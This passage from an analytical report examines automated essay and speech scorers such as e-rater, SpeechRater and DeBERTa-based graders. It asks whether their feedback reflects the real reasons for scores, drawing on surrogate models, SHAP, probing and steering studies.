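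Essays written by language models provide a larger test, because they can combine nearly faultless language with shallow reasoning. Zhong and colleagues had ten models write 2,000 essays on two topics from the GRE, a graduate-school admission test. E-rater and trained GRE raters, who did not know that a machine had written any of the essays, scored them from 0 to 6. E-rater gave every model's essays a higher average score than the human raters did.

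| Model that wrote the essays | Average human score | Average e-rater score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Llama | 1.82 | 4.04 |

The gap was largest for Llama, an older model. E-rater gave 78.5% of its essays a 4 or higher, while human raters gave 1.5% of them a 4 and none a higher score. The models tested are old now, but the results still show that e-rater can give high scores to well-written essays with poor reasoning. Hao argues that e-rater is not flawed and that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That may fairly explain why e-rater was built as it was, but a student who receives a 4 still cannot take it as a judgment of their reasoning. On the GRE, ETS combines e-rater with human ratings, and its software screens out some unsuitable essays before scoring. Without such precautions, e-rater has also given high scores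 to nonsense essays.

### Whether revising helps

A student who follows Criterion's feedback can raise the score without improving the writing, because the comments on errors and the error features come from the same counts. Removing anything the program has flagged tends to raise the score, even if the program was wrong to flag it. The grammar checker that Attali and Burstein describe looks for combinations of neighbouring words, or parts of speech, that are much rarer than expected in edited English. A student who replaces a correct but unusual phrase with a common one would remove the flag and gain a little credit, but might gain nothing by replacing a weak example with a convincing one of the same length.

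A study of revision therefore needs a measure besides the program's own score. Raters could judge whether the essay had improved by comparing the two drafts without knowing which came first. A later essay, written without help, would show whether the student had learned anything. The study would also need a group that revised without the comments, because many second drafts are better even without them.

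Deane and Quinlan's results give some indirect evidence about which revisions might matter to raters. They reduced many measurements of student essays to a few broader factors and compared these with human scores on persuasive and expository essays, about 570 to 590 of each. The factor they call elaboration, which is mostly length, correlated .48 with the persuasive scores and .53 with the expository scores. The correlations were only −.09 and −.13 for verb errors, and −.24 and −.28 for spelling and similar errors. These correlations compare different students, so they cannot show what would happen if one student corrected an essay, but they suggest that an essay with its verbs corrected would often receive much the same human score as before.

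### Two ways to connect feedback to features

Using the scoring features to choose feedback is one way to keep it close to the score. eRevise, a system for student writing about a source text, selects feedback using the features that score the use of evidence. If one of those features is low, advice to work on evidence has a basis in the scoring formula.

The feedback message still needs to be checked against the feature, because the message may describe more than the feature measures. If a feature counts how many details from the source an essay mentions, "Use more details from the article" describes it accurately, but "Explain your evidence more convincingly" does not, because a student could do that without changing the count. A tester could write two revisions of an essay, one that adds details and one that explains the existing details better, and see which raises the score.

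ArguLens, an open-source system for argumentative essays, uses one model to score essays and another to write feedback (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *ArguLens*). The scorer combines 31 features in a large set of decision trees. Sixteen features concern words, eight concern sentence structure and seven concern the argument, such as the number of claims. A language model then writes the feedback using the essay, the predicted score and 14 of the 31 features.

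Each of the 14 features is labeled Low, Medium or High, based on how the essay compares with others in a large collection. For example, an average word length below 4.22 letters is Low, and one above 4.54 is High. Only the language model receives these labels, not the scorer, so changing "Low" to "High" could completely change the comments but would not change the score.

The labels describe the essay accurately, and the instructions forbid the model to invent measurements. But the model is not told how much any feature contributed to the score, and it receives no information about 17 of them. It is also given the score before it writes, so it can easily select facts that seem to justify that score. The labels treat lower values as better for four measures of sentence structure, but a set of decision trees might raise the score for a higher value in some essays.

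The feedback can also give a feature more space than its effect on the score warrants. Every report has a section on sentence structure, and five of the 14 features shown to the model concern it. In the developers' tests, a scorer with only the word features reached an agreement (QWK) of .750 with human scores. Adding sentence structure raised this to .759, and adding the argument features raised it to .813. Those tests used argument labels assigned by people, whereas the working system has to predict them. A full section of feedback on sentence structure is therefore no sign that it mattered much to the score, although the small gain doesn't prove that it had little effect on any given score, because the features overlap.

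The developers have not yet had people evaluate the feedback. They plan to ask raters about its relevance, usefulness for revision and tone, but those ratings would not show whether the feedback explains the score. To test that, one could calculate SHAP values for all 31 features of each essay and see how often the comments mention the features with the largest negative values.

### When advice need not match the formula

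There is a good argument for letting feedback differ from the scoring formula, because feedback that follows the formula could teach students less well. A teacher may comment on commas because a student can learn the rule this week, even if commas hardly affected the mark. A formula that relies on the average length of an essay's parts would justify the advice "write longer paragraphs", but Deane and Quinlan note that writing manuals warn against wordiness. A developer might reasonably leave that advice out and help the student find a better example.

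This defence works for feedback that the program presents as advice. It fails when the comments appear under a heading such as "Why you got this score", or when a student must rely on them to decide what to practise before an examination. In the worked example, a learner with one evening to prepare would spend it on grammar and receive another 3. The comments can also mislead a student who is considering an appeal by pointing to errors that had little effect on the score.

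A developer can keep the teaching advice and separately show what contributed most to the score, under plain names such as "average length of the parts of your essay". Developers who find those names embarrassing can reconsider the weights, since Attali's equal-weights test showed that e-rater could depend less on length and remain just as reliable.

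## Speech scores and the feedback speakers receive

A program has to turn a recording into words and timings before it can measure the grammar or fluency of a spoken answer. A mistake at that stage can affect both the score and the feedback, so a speaker may lose marks for an error that exists only in the program's transcript. Essay-scoring programs don't have this problem because they receive the words the student typed.

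### From the recording to the report

SpeechRater is ETS's engine for scoring spontaneous speech. ETS has used it to score TOEFL practice tests since 2006, according to ETS's *The SpeechRater® Service*, and later introduced it in the TOEFL itself.

Suppose a learner talks for 45 seconds about a favourite place. A speech recognizer produces a transcript with the start and end time of each word. Other software calculates features from the recording and the timed transcript, and a scoring model combines these features into a score. The learner then receives a report with the score and perhaps some feedback.

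As with e-rater, the features measure less than their labels suggest. *Feature selection for automated speech scoring* (Loukina, Zechner and colleagues, 2015) uses 75 features covering fluency, pronunciation, prosody (rhythm and intonation), grammar and vocabulary. One fluency feature is speech rate, in words or syllables per second. A pronunciation feature, the "acoustic model score", reflects how well the sounds fit the recognizer's model of how words sound. A grammar feature, the "language model score", reflects how probable the sequence of words is, so a correct but unusual sentence can score badly. A vocabulary feature measures how common the words are.

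The models were built to predict scores from human raters, who considered, among other things, how well speakers developed the topic. None of the models' 75 features measured content, so "You did not develop your ideas" could not have been the real reason for a score they produced. ETS researchers have since built features for content and coherence, so a tester has to ask which of them the current formula uses.

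### How features were chosen for the score

Loukina and colleagues compared a model using 12 of the 75 features, picked by hand by an expert in language learning, with several models that chose features automatically. They trained the models on 9,956 answers and tested them on 47,642 others, all scored from 1 to 4. Of the automatic methods, they preferred a version of Lasso, a type of regression that drops less useful features by setting their weights to zero. It kept 25 features, and its scores correlated at .65 with the raters' scores, compared with .61 for the expert's model. Two raters' scores for the same answer correlated at .62.

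A model with all 75 features did slightly better, at .67, but almost half of its weights were negative, even though the researchers had arranged every feature so that higher values went with higher human scores. This happened partly because many features overlapped. For example, if a formula gives words per second a weight of +0.5 and syllables per second a weight of −0.3, a report of each feature's contribution could show a fluent speaker that a high syllable rate lowered the score. The report would describe the formula accurately, but the speaker couldn't use it to improve. The preferred model allowed only positive weights, which lowered the correlation by about .02. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) note in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* that later versions of SpeechRater also aimed to reduce the overlap between features, such as the version described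 in *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018).

The table shows each area's share of the total weight in the two research models and whether ETS names the area when it advertises SpeechRater's feedback.

| Area | Expert's 12 features | Lasso's 25 features | Named in ETS's description of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | .580 | .527 | Yes |
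| Pronunciation | .098 | .151 | Yes |
| Prosody | .080 | .035 | No |
| Grammar | .155 | .103 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | .086 | .183 | Yes |

Fluency has more than half of the weight in both models, but they weight grammar and vocabulary differently. A speaker one standard deviation below average on every grammar and vocabulary feature loses more for grammar under the expert's formula and more for vocabulary under the other. Yet both formulas predict human scores about as well as a second rater does.

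### How features were chosen for feedback

Features for feedback had to meet a different standard. Gu and Davis (2020), in *Providing SpeechRater Feature Performance as Feedback on Spoken Responses*, describe an initial selection in which experts judged how usable and useful each feature would be. Learners also had to be able to understand what a feature measured, and they note that some definitions are clearer than others. Speech rate is easy to explain to a learner, but an acoustic model score is hard to explain even if it contributes a lot to the total score.

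The two sets of features therefore cover some of the same areas, as the table shows, but a feature can qualify for one set and not the other. A report that gives four areas equal space would also make grammar seem as important as fluency, although fluency had roughly four to five times as much weight as grammar in the research models.

Gu, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Using spoken language technology for generating feedback to prepare for the TOEFL*, asked test takers and language teachers to evaluate three kinds of machine-generated feedback: a score for each task, a sub-score for each domain of speaking, and scores for individual features. The vast majority found all three useful, though the teachers were slightly more sceptical than the students. These opinions don't show whether the feedback gives the real reasons for a speaker's score.

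The three displays also differ in how much they explain. A task score includes no reason for the result, while a feature score provides one, even if the feature had very little weight.

### Why a good predictor can be poor advice

Speaking rate is among the best predictors of human fluency scores, so "talk faster" might seem to be sound advice. But the usual measure mixes two things:

$$\frac{\text{words}}{\text{total time}} = \frac{\text{words}}{\text{speaking time}} \times \frac{\text{speaking time}}{\text{total time}}$$

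The first factor on the right is articulation rate, the number of words per second of actual speech. The second is the share of the time spent speaking. If a learner says 90 words in a minute and is silent for 24 seconds of it, the articulation rate is 2.5 words per second and the overall rate is 1.5. The learner could raise the overall rate to 1.8 by speaking at 3 words per second with the same proportion of silence, or by keeping the same articulation rate and cutting the silence to about 17 seconds.

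*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) provides evidence for the second route. Uehara, who works for the company Aflo Technologies, analyzed 130 recordings of English learners in role-played conversations, each scored by about 80 trained raters. The average fluency rating correlated .68 with overall speaking rate, −.72 with the proportion of silence, and .75 with the average number of words between pauses. Articulation rate showed no relationship with the ratings, yet it is the measure a learner would change by rushing the words in response to the feedback "talk faster."

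"Pause less" is better advice but still incomplete, because a speaker may be pausing to search for a word. Research that Uehara reviews found that second-language speakers pause disproportionately within clauses, and that these pauses make them sound less fluent than other pauses do. A learner who removes the pauses between sentences might raise the measured rate without sounding more fluent. Practising useful phrases until they come easily might reduce the pauses within clauses.

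A tester can check the advice to "talk faster" by editing two copies of a recording. Software can speed up the words in one copy and shorten the silences in the other until both have the same number of words per second. A formula that uses only words per second will raise both scores equally. If human listeners think only the copy with shorter silences sounds more fluent, "talk faster" describes the formula correctly but is poor advice for speaking to people.

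### Errors the speaker never made

If a learner says "she walks to work" and the recognizer transcribes it as "she walk to work", the feedback may recommend practising verb endings. Recognizers may also silently correct a real mistake, because they favour likely sequences of words. If the recognizer misses a quiet word, a program that finds pauses by looking for gaps between words may count the missing word as a pause.

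The comment about verb endings may be a faithful explanation of the score even though it is false about the speech. If the scoring model used the same transcript, the missing "s" could have lowered the score. For spoken answers, a tester therefore has to check both whether the stated reason affected the score and whether the speaker did what the program reports.

Weaker speakers probably receive more of these false comments. In the Speak & Improve corpus, a large collection of learners' recordings, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of .657 between human scores and the speech recognizer's average word-confidence scores. This suggests that transcripts are least reliable for the learners who most need accurate feedback, although confidence scores don't directly measure errors. An unfamiliar accent could also make transcripts less reliable at any level of proficiency.

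Some systems use the recognizer's confidence as a scoring feature. Uehara's formula uses it to represent intelligibility, one of five equally weighted measures. A noisy microphone could lower this measure even if every listener would have understood the speaker. In conversations, the program also has to work out who is speaking. Uehara's speaker-separation software could not reliably tell learners from interviewers by voice alone, so the main analysis used transcripts of only the learners' words. Without such transcripts, a learner might receive comments on the interviewer's grammar.

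Testers can measure how often recognition errors affect the feedback by having a person transcribe a sample of recordings, then running both the human and automatic transcripts through the program. If the corrected transcript removes a comment and raises the score, the recognition error had lowered the score. A comment that disappears without changing the score was wrong about the speech and did not explain the score. Testers should report the results separately by proficiency and accent. Developers can also show learners the transcript beside a replay button, so that they can hear whether they said "walks".

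### What TOEFL leaves to human raters

Until the redesign of January 2026, people and SpeechRater both scored the speaking section of the TOEFL. According to *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring*, published by My Speaking Score, a company that licenses SpeechRater, a human rater gave each of the four answers one overall mark from 0 to 4, SpeechRater scored the same answers from the features it measured, and ETS combined the results. The raters could judge the development of ideas, which the software measured poorly, but because they gave only an overall mark, candidates could not see how much their ideas had contributed.

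The new speaking section has 11 items and lasts about eight minutes. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026), its "proprietary AI scoring engine" scores the answers, while human ratings are used to train the engine and provide oversight. TOEFL Resources (2025), a test-preparation website, quotes the technical manual as saying that human raters step in when the automated scoring "lacks confidence or encounters difficulty". It also quotes another ETS document, which says that raters review a sample of the machine-scored answers.

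This changes which reasons for a score can be true. If no rater hears an answer, weak ideas can lower its score only through something the engine measures, whereas when a rater heard every answer, they could lower it even if all the measured features were good. The change matters little in "Listen and Repeat", where the candidate only has to repeat a sentence whose words are set in advance. It matters much more in "Take an Interview", which Manna describes as a measure of speaking "spontaneously and meaningfully".

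### Graders without named features

Newer speech graders are often neural networks that take in a transcript or the recording itself. Knowing which input a grader receives can rule out some reasons for its scores. A transcript doesn't record accent, so if a grader receives only a transcript, "your pronunciation lowered your score" would be false unless the pronunciation caused speech recognition errors.

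Gao and colleagues tested whether automated graders relied on length by comparing how strongly the graders' scores and human scores correlated with the length of an answer. They used a text model called ModernBERT and an audio model called wav2vec 2.0, both trained on scored answers. Word count correlated .659 with the human scores and .872 with the text model's scores. Speaking time correlated .450 with the human scores and .705 with the audio model's. Gao and colleagues concluded that both models relied too much on length.

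That conclusion needs stronger evidence, because a well-trained model should follow length more closely than the human scores do. Human scores vary partly for reasons that a transcript cannot reveal, such as pronunciation and inconsistent raters. A model that makes the best possible prediction from the transcript leaves this variation out, so length accounts for a larger share of what remains. For ordinary correlations, the expected value is

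$$r(\text{model}, \text{words}) = \frac{r(\text{human}, \text{words})}{r(\text{model}, \text{human})} = \frac{.659}{.758} \approx .87$$

This is almost exactly the figure for the text model. The same calculation gives .74 for the audio model, slightly more than the observed .705. Gao and colleagues used rank correlations, so the match is only approximate, but their figures can be explained without assuming that the models rely too much on length. Testers could check this more directly with a counterfactual test, adding a repeated sentence to each answer and seeing whether the score rises.

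Gao and colleagues also reduced the correlation with length by adding a penalty during training for following word count or speaking time. A moderate penalty brought the correlation down to the level found in human scores, with little loss of accuracy for the text model and a moderate loss for the audio model.

Researchers can also examine a grader's internal activity, but information found there does not necessarily affect the score. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, studied a grader based on the speech model Whisper. A simple classifier could identify a speaker's gender from the grader's internal activity with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Yet shifting that activity in the direction associated with gender hardly changed the predicted score. Similarly, finding that a grader represents hesitation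 would not show that hesitation lowered anyone's mark.

Speech-language models, which accept audio and answer in text, can write a reason for the score themselves. Their comments on fluency may sound equally confident whether or not they can judge it. In studies that Uehara cites, Qwen2-Audio's fluency scores had a correlation of only .053 with human scores without training for the task, while a version trained for it reached up to .85.

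A model may not make good use of relevant evidence even when it has it. Uehara gave a text-only language model the same transcripts with the pauses described in different ways. When the prompt gave overall pause statistics, the model's scores correlated .77 with the human ratings. When the prompt marked the position of each pause instead, the correlation was .71, a difference small enough to be chance. Marking the positions brought no detectable gain in accuracy, although it could still have changed individual scores. A tester can check a comment such as "you paused in the middle of clauses" by moving the pauses to the ends of clauses and seeing whether the score changes.

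### Separate scores for separate skills

Many graders now give a score for each criterion, but a high correlation with human criterion scores is weak evidence that they assess each criterion separately. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4.1 on 140 English essays, mostly by Asian learners, with reference scores based on 12 consistent raters. GPT-4.1's scores for complexity of language correlated .848 with the reference scores for complexity. When the researchers asked it only for an overall score, that score correlated even more strongly with the reference scores for complexity, at .927. A program could therefore repeat its overall score under ten criteria and appear to assess each one separately.

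Bannò and colleagues propose comparing each learner's skills with one another. They standardize every criterion score, then subtract it from the learner's average across the criteria. Suppose a learner's standardized scores are −1.0 for accuracy, −1.1 for fluency and −0.3 for logic. All three are below the average for other learners, but the learner's own average is −0.8, so logic is a relative strength. A program whose scores reflect only a general impression cannot detect that strength.

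On this stricter test, neither the models nor individual raters did very well. The researchers scored both on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards correct identifications and heavily penalizes false alarms. Random guessing would score about 12.

| | Finding relative weaknesses | Finding relative strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 |
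| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

Bannò and colleagues conclude that language models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The averages give this limited support, because GPT-4.1 was the only model to beat a single rater on weaknesses, and Llama narrowly beat the rater on strengths. Two raters combined outperformed every model on average.

These results are for essays, but the same archive contains the speeches that Uehara used, rated on the same ten criteria. Developers of speech graders could use them to check whether a low fluency score identifies a particular learner's weakness or just repeats the overall result.

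## Neural scorers whose features cannot be read directly

A tester who has e-rater's weights can work out how much each feature raised or lowered a score. A neural scorer has no named features, so testers can't explain its scores this way.

Testers can train a simpler, readable model to imitate the scorer and then study the imitation, or they can examine the network's internal activity and alter it to see whether the score changes. Imitation needs only a large set of responses and the scorer's scores for them, so an examination board could try it on a product it has bought. Examining or altering internal activity requires a copy of the network.

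### Building an imitation

The tester runs the scorer on several thousand responses and records its scores. Other software measures readable features of the same responses, such as sentence length or word variety. The tester then trains a surrogate model to predict the scorer's scores from those features. The tester does not use the raters' scores at this stage, because the surrogate should reproduce whatever the scorer does, including its mistakes. Finally, the tester checks the surrogate's predictions on responses it was not trained on.

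Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the scorer's scores. A common measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of } (s - p)^2}{\text{sum of } (s - m)^2}$$

For each response, $s$ is the scorer's score and $p$ is the surrogate's prediction of it, and $m$ is the scorer's average score over all the responses. Suppose the scorer gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the surrogate predicts 2.5, 3, 4 and 4.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared distances of the scores from their average of 3.5 add up to 5, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.5/5 = .90. A surrogate that predicted 3.5 for every essay would have an $R^2$ of 0.

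If fidelity is low, the surrogate's reasons don't explain the neural scorer's scores. Even a surrogate with high fidelity can give the wrong reasons. In the earlier example, the length scorer and the error scorer gave the same four essays identical scores, so a surrogate that used only word count would match the error scorer with an $R^2$ of 1 and wrongly give length as the reason for its scores.

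### Dividing a prediction among the features

Once the surrogate is accurate enough, SHAP values can show which features the surrogate relied on. For a single essay, each feature's SHAP value is its share of the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the surrogate's average prediction. The table gives invented predictions for a long essay with few errors.

| What the surrogate knows about the essay | Predicted score |
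|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 |
| Its length | 3.6 |
| Its error rate | 3.2 |
| Both | 4.4 |

The two features together add 1.4 points, but the credit for each depends on which is added first. If length is added first, it adds 0.6 and the error rate adds 0.8. If the error rate is added first, it adds 0.2 and length adds 1.2. SHAP averages over the two orders, so length gets (0.6 + 1.2)/2 = 0.9 and the error rate gets (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, which add up to 1.4.

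Software usually "hides" a feature by filling in values from other essays and averaging the resulting predictions. This can produce combinations that no student would write, such as 400 words in two sentences. When features overlap, as word count and sentence count do, the credit may go to one or both, depending on how the surrogate's training turned out. To rank features across a whole test, researchers average the sizes of the SHAP values and ignore their signs, so a high rank doesn't show whether more of the feature raises or lowers the score.

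Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, applied SHAP to neural networks that scored the style of seventh-grade students' writing about patience. The networks received 282 measured features instead of the text, so Kumar and Boulanger could explain the scorer without first building a surrogate. Among 314 test essays, word count raised some predicted scores by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6 and lowered others by up to 1.0. SHAP also showed that the network raised scores for essays with large numbers of sentence fragments and lowered them for essays with none, so a faithful explanation of its scores would have been bad writing advice.

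Kumar and Boulanger also checked how well the explanations predicted the network's behaviour. They repeatedly blanked out a random quarter of the features and compared the change in the score with the change that the SHAP values implied. At a threshold of 0.1 points, the explanations of their best network had a precision of 73% (the share of predicted changes that were right) and a recall of 52% (the share of actual changes that were predicted). SHAP values add up correctly for the unaltered essay, but they can predict poorly what happens when several features change at once.

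One student's essay scored 3.47 after corrections to its spelling and sentence breaks, and SHAP showed that repeating verbs in neighbouring sentences was lowering its score. Changing that feature alone was predicted to raise the score to 3.65 at most. When the researchers replaced the repeated verbs with others, such as "exhibited" and "demonstrate", the score rose to 3.98. This was almost three times the largest predicted gain, probably because the new verbs also changed the vocabulary features. The essay would now receive a 4 instead of a 3, although it still contained errors, such as the statement that half of the students "become bushy when its lunch time".

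### A surrogate for a scorer that reads the text

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) reports the most detailed use of a surrogate on scorers that work from the text itself. The data were about 12,700 responses to each of three writing tasks for grades 6 and 8, with raters' scores for two traits. Expression covers matters such as development, organization and style, while Conventions covers grammar, usage and mechanics. Hemenway and Wolfe trained six scorers based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, one for each combination of task and trait. The scorers agreed closely with the raters, with a QWK between about .78 and .89. Nobody used these scorers to report students' results.

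Hemenway and Wolfe then described every response with 61 features and compared four ways of using them to reproduce the scorers' predictions.

| How the surrogate used the 61 features | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Tested on new responses |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of clusters of correlated features | .26 to .55 | No |
| Averages of six groups chosen from theory | .33 to .57 | No |
| Up to eight statistical factors | .43 to .86 | No |
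| The separate features, in a random forest | .81 to .95 | Yes |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, had the highest fidelity for all six scorers even though its test was harder. The six groups chosen from theory, with names like "Cohesion" and "Grammar/Mechanics", would have been the easiest to explain to a teacher, but in some conditions they reproduced only a third of the variation in scores.

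The comparison can't show why the forest did better, because the forest had two advantages. It kept the features separate and could use thresholds and combinations, whereas the other three surrogates were weighted sums of a few averages or factors. Testing a weighted sum of all 61 features would have helped to separate these advantages. If that sum had done nearly as well as the forest, it would also have been a much simpler explanation.

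Even the forest, with an $R^2$ between .81 and .95, has a typical error between 44% and 22% of a standard deviation of the scorer's predictions. For a particular student, that may be larger than the SHAP value of any one feature. These surrogates are therefore better suited to describing how a scorer generally assigns scores than to explaining why one student's essay got a 3.

Different surrogates for the same scorer may also yield different reasons. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) studied surrogates of a social simulation rather than an essay scorer. It found that SHAP patterns differed between groups of surrogates, and that most explanations described the surrogate more than the simulation. A tester with one accurate surrogate should fit another of a different type and check whether the leading features stay the same.

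### What the leading features were

The most important feature in all six forests was "cohesion strength". It combines the number of words that neighbouring sentences share with the number of sentences, so it partly measures how much the student wrote. "Response completeness", another leading feature, is the number of sentences up to a maximum of five. "Evidence strength" combines response completeness with words that signal references to the text, so it also depends partly on the number of sentences. A student who saw only these names would think that the scorer had judged something deeper, as with e-rater's "development". Hemenway and Wolfe warn that the importance of such a composite doesn't mean that DeBERTa computes anything like it.

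The scorers for Expression and Conventions shared most of their most important features. Of the top 20 for Expression, between 15 and 18 were also in the top 20 for Conventions. Two random selections of 20 from 61 features would share about seven. The scorers differed mainly in emphasis, as vocabulary features counted for more in Expression, and clause length, readability and sentence control counted for more in Conventions.

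Training the networks separately therefore did not keep their leading features from overlapping. The networks shared no parameters after training began, so the overlap must come from the essays, from halo effects in the raters' marks, or from the features, several of which share components. It would be useful to compare the overlap with the correlation between the raters' marks for the two traits.

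### How well the features matched the rubric

Hemenway and Wolfe next asked how much of the surrogate's reliance fell on features that belong to the rubric. They took the 15 most important features for each scorer and calculated

$$A = \frac{\text{importance of the features that match the rubric}}{\text{importance of all 15 features}}$$

The result was 90% to 95% for Expression and 12% to 18% for Conventions. Taken at face value, this means the Conventions scorers gave marks mostly for something other than conventions, but there are three reasons for caution.

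One researcher decided which features matched which parts of the rubric, and nobody independently checked the decisions. Cohesion strength counted as a match for Expression but evidently not for Conventions. If it accounted for half of the importance in both scorers, the percentage would be at least 50% for Expression and at most 50% for Conventions, even though both scorers relied on it equally. Since most of the leading features were the same for both traits, much of the difference between the two percentages may come from how the researcher matched features to the rubric.

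The researchers had also designed several composite features with the rubric in mind, so a feature called "analytical sophistication" matches a rubric that rewards analysis partly by design. This makes the high figure for Expression less impressive than it looks.

The measures of grammar were crude as well. One checked for a few patterns of faulty subject-verb agreement. The punctuation measure checked for things like repeated full stops and missing spaces. Another measure was the share of words in their dictionary form, so correctly writing "walked" instead of "walk" lowered it. None of the mechanics measures that Hemenway and Wolfe describe checks spelling. If the scorers responded to spelling or most kinds of grammatical error, the surrogate could capture that only through features that happened to correlate with those errors, such as cohesion strength.

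Hemenway and Wolfe say they cannot tell whether the scorers, the features or the matching caused the low figure. A counterfactual test could narrow down the cause. A tester could add grammar and spelling errors to copies of several hundred responses, leaving the sentences and ideas in place, and score them again. If the Conventions score fell sharply, the scorer was responding to errors that the features had missed. If it hardly moved, "errors in conventions lowered your score" would be a false reason for most students.

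### Finding information inside the network

Researchers with access to the network don't need a surrogate model. One method uses the network's own calculations to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), an average of 31% of an essay's words was enough to reproduce one neural scorer's result to within a point, and 51% was enough for another. Highlighting these words shows which ones affected the score but not why. If "because" is highlighted, the score may reflect the argument or only the presence of the word.

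Other methods look further inside the network. A network processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses. Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, looked for activations that rose and fell together across essays. They studied four scorers, trained separately for organization, main idea, support and language, and used correlation to match the groups of activations with readable features. For the organization scorer, 41% of the matching feature groups concerned rhetorical structure, such as contrast and evidence, compared with 23% for the main-idea scorer. This difference is reassuring, but activations in every scorer also correlated with simple counts, probably mainly the number of paragraphs.

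Fiacco and colleagues accepted any correlation above .2, so a feature could count even if it accounted for as little as 4% of the variation in a group of activations. Correlations can also mislead. In their study, some activations correlated with facts about the students' schools, including their ethnic make-up. This looked like bias, but the activations may have reflected the essay topic, because certain schools had supplied all of the essays on certain topics.

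A more direct method is probing. Researchers record the activations for many essays and train a simple model, the probe, to predict something from them, such as the raters' score. If the probe succeeds on new essays, the activations contain information about what it predicts. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) probed general-purpose language models that nobody had trained to score essays. Their best probes for Llama 2 reached an average QWK of .652 on topics absent from the probes' training data. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used the test essays to pick the best of many probes.

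Another result from Chi and colleagues shows why a successful probe doesn't reveal a scorer's reasons. When they gave the model only the essay, without the topic or any request to evaluate it, the probes still reached .527. The model's activations contained a good deal of information about quality even though it was not judging anything. Some of that information may simply be the essay's length, which a probe could use to do fairly well because longer essays tend to get higher scores.

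### Changing the activity

Steering goes further than probing by altering the activations and measuring the effect on the score. In Labroo, Qian and Knill's earlier study of a speech grader, a probe could identify a speaker's gender, but shifting the corresponding activations hardly changed the score. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, used both methods to test whether language models apply a rubric's criteria separately.

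They studied 25 openly available base models, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or score responses. The models had between 0.13 and 10.31 billion parameters. The study used 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. These were short answers, emails and essays, with overall scores from human raters.

The probes predicted the raters' scores best for the essays, with an average $R^2$ of .77 at the best layer, compared with .63 for the emails and .43 for the short answers. After a correction for trying many layers, the probes did better than chance on essays in all 25 models, but on short answers in only nine. The information usually faded by the last layer, just before the model produces its score. In 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, a probe at that layer did worse than guessing the average score. So the models contained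 information about quality that their own scores may not have used.

To find the activity associated with each criterion, Huang and colleagues took 26 high-scoring responses and had another language model spoil each of them on one criterion at a time. For grammar, it changed "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give". Two trained graders, working separately, correctly identified the spoiled criterion in all 104 versions. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the versions with bad grammar from the average for the originals to get the "grammar direction". They found directions for vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, task relevance, and argument relevance in the same way.

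On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the directions for grammar and vocabulary had a similarity of .49, and those for grammar and argument relevance −.10. Grammar and spelling had a similarity of 1.00, perhaps partly because at least one version with spoiled spelling had also lost its capital letters. Chi and colleagues had found similarities above .8 between traits for most topics, but they compared high-scoring with low-scoring essays. Such essays usually differ in many ways at once, so the directions would be similar even if the model represented the traits separately.

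For the steering test, Huang and colleagues added a direction to the activations while the model processed a spoiled response. They calculated the score by weighting each possible mark by the probability the model gave it, so a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4 would count as 3.4. Five of the six directions raised the scores of responses spoiled on the same criterion, by averages of 0.17 to 0.36 points. The sixth, for argument relevance, had no detectable effect.

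They then tested whether adding the direction that matches a response's weakness helps more than adding a mismatched one, for example whether a response with bad grammar gains more from the grammar direction than from the vocabulary direction. On average, the matching direction did better by only 0.0074 points, about 2% of its effect. They detected no advantage for the matching direction in any of the ten possible comparisons among the four criteria that they could measure reliably and that moved the score. The advantage was larger, about 8%, for the quarter of the directions that they had measured most reliably, so noise may have hidden some of it.

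### What the steering result means

Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria all work through one shared control. Their main comparison supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the models gave only one overall score. Suppose a teacher judges grammar and vocabulary independently and adds the two marks. For an essay with bad grammar, raising the grammar mark by one point increases the total by one point, and so does raising the vocabulary mark. The matching change, to grammar, therefore has no advantage even though the two judgments are independent. It would have one only if the criteria interacted, for example if extra credit for vocabulary counted for little once vocabulary was already good.

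In a more informative check, the researchers removed the part shared by all the directions for a task and added what was left of each. These remainders no longer raised the score and did about as badly as a random direction, so most of the effect came from something the criteria share. That fits a single general judgment, but it also fits a model that evaluated the criteria separately and had already combined them by the layer where the researchers intervened. When they removed only the overlap between two criteria at a time, both remainders still raised the score relative to a random direction, by similar amounts.

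A sharper experiment would be to get separate grammar and vocabulary scores from the model, add the grammar direction, and check whether the vocabulary score rises as much as the grammar score.

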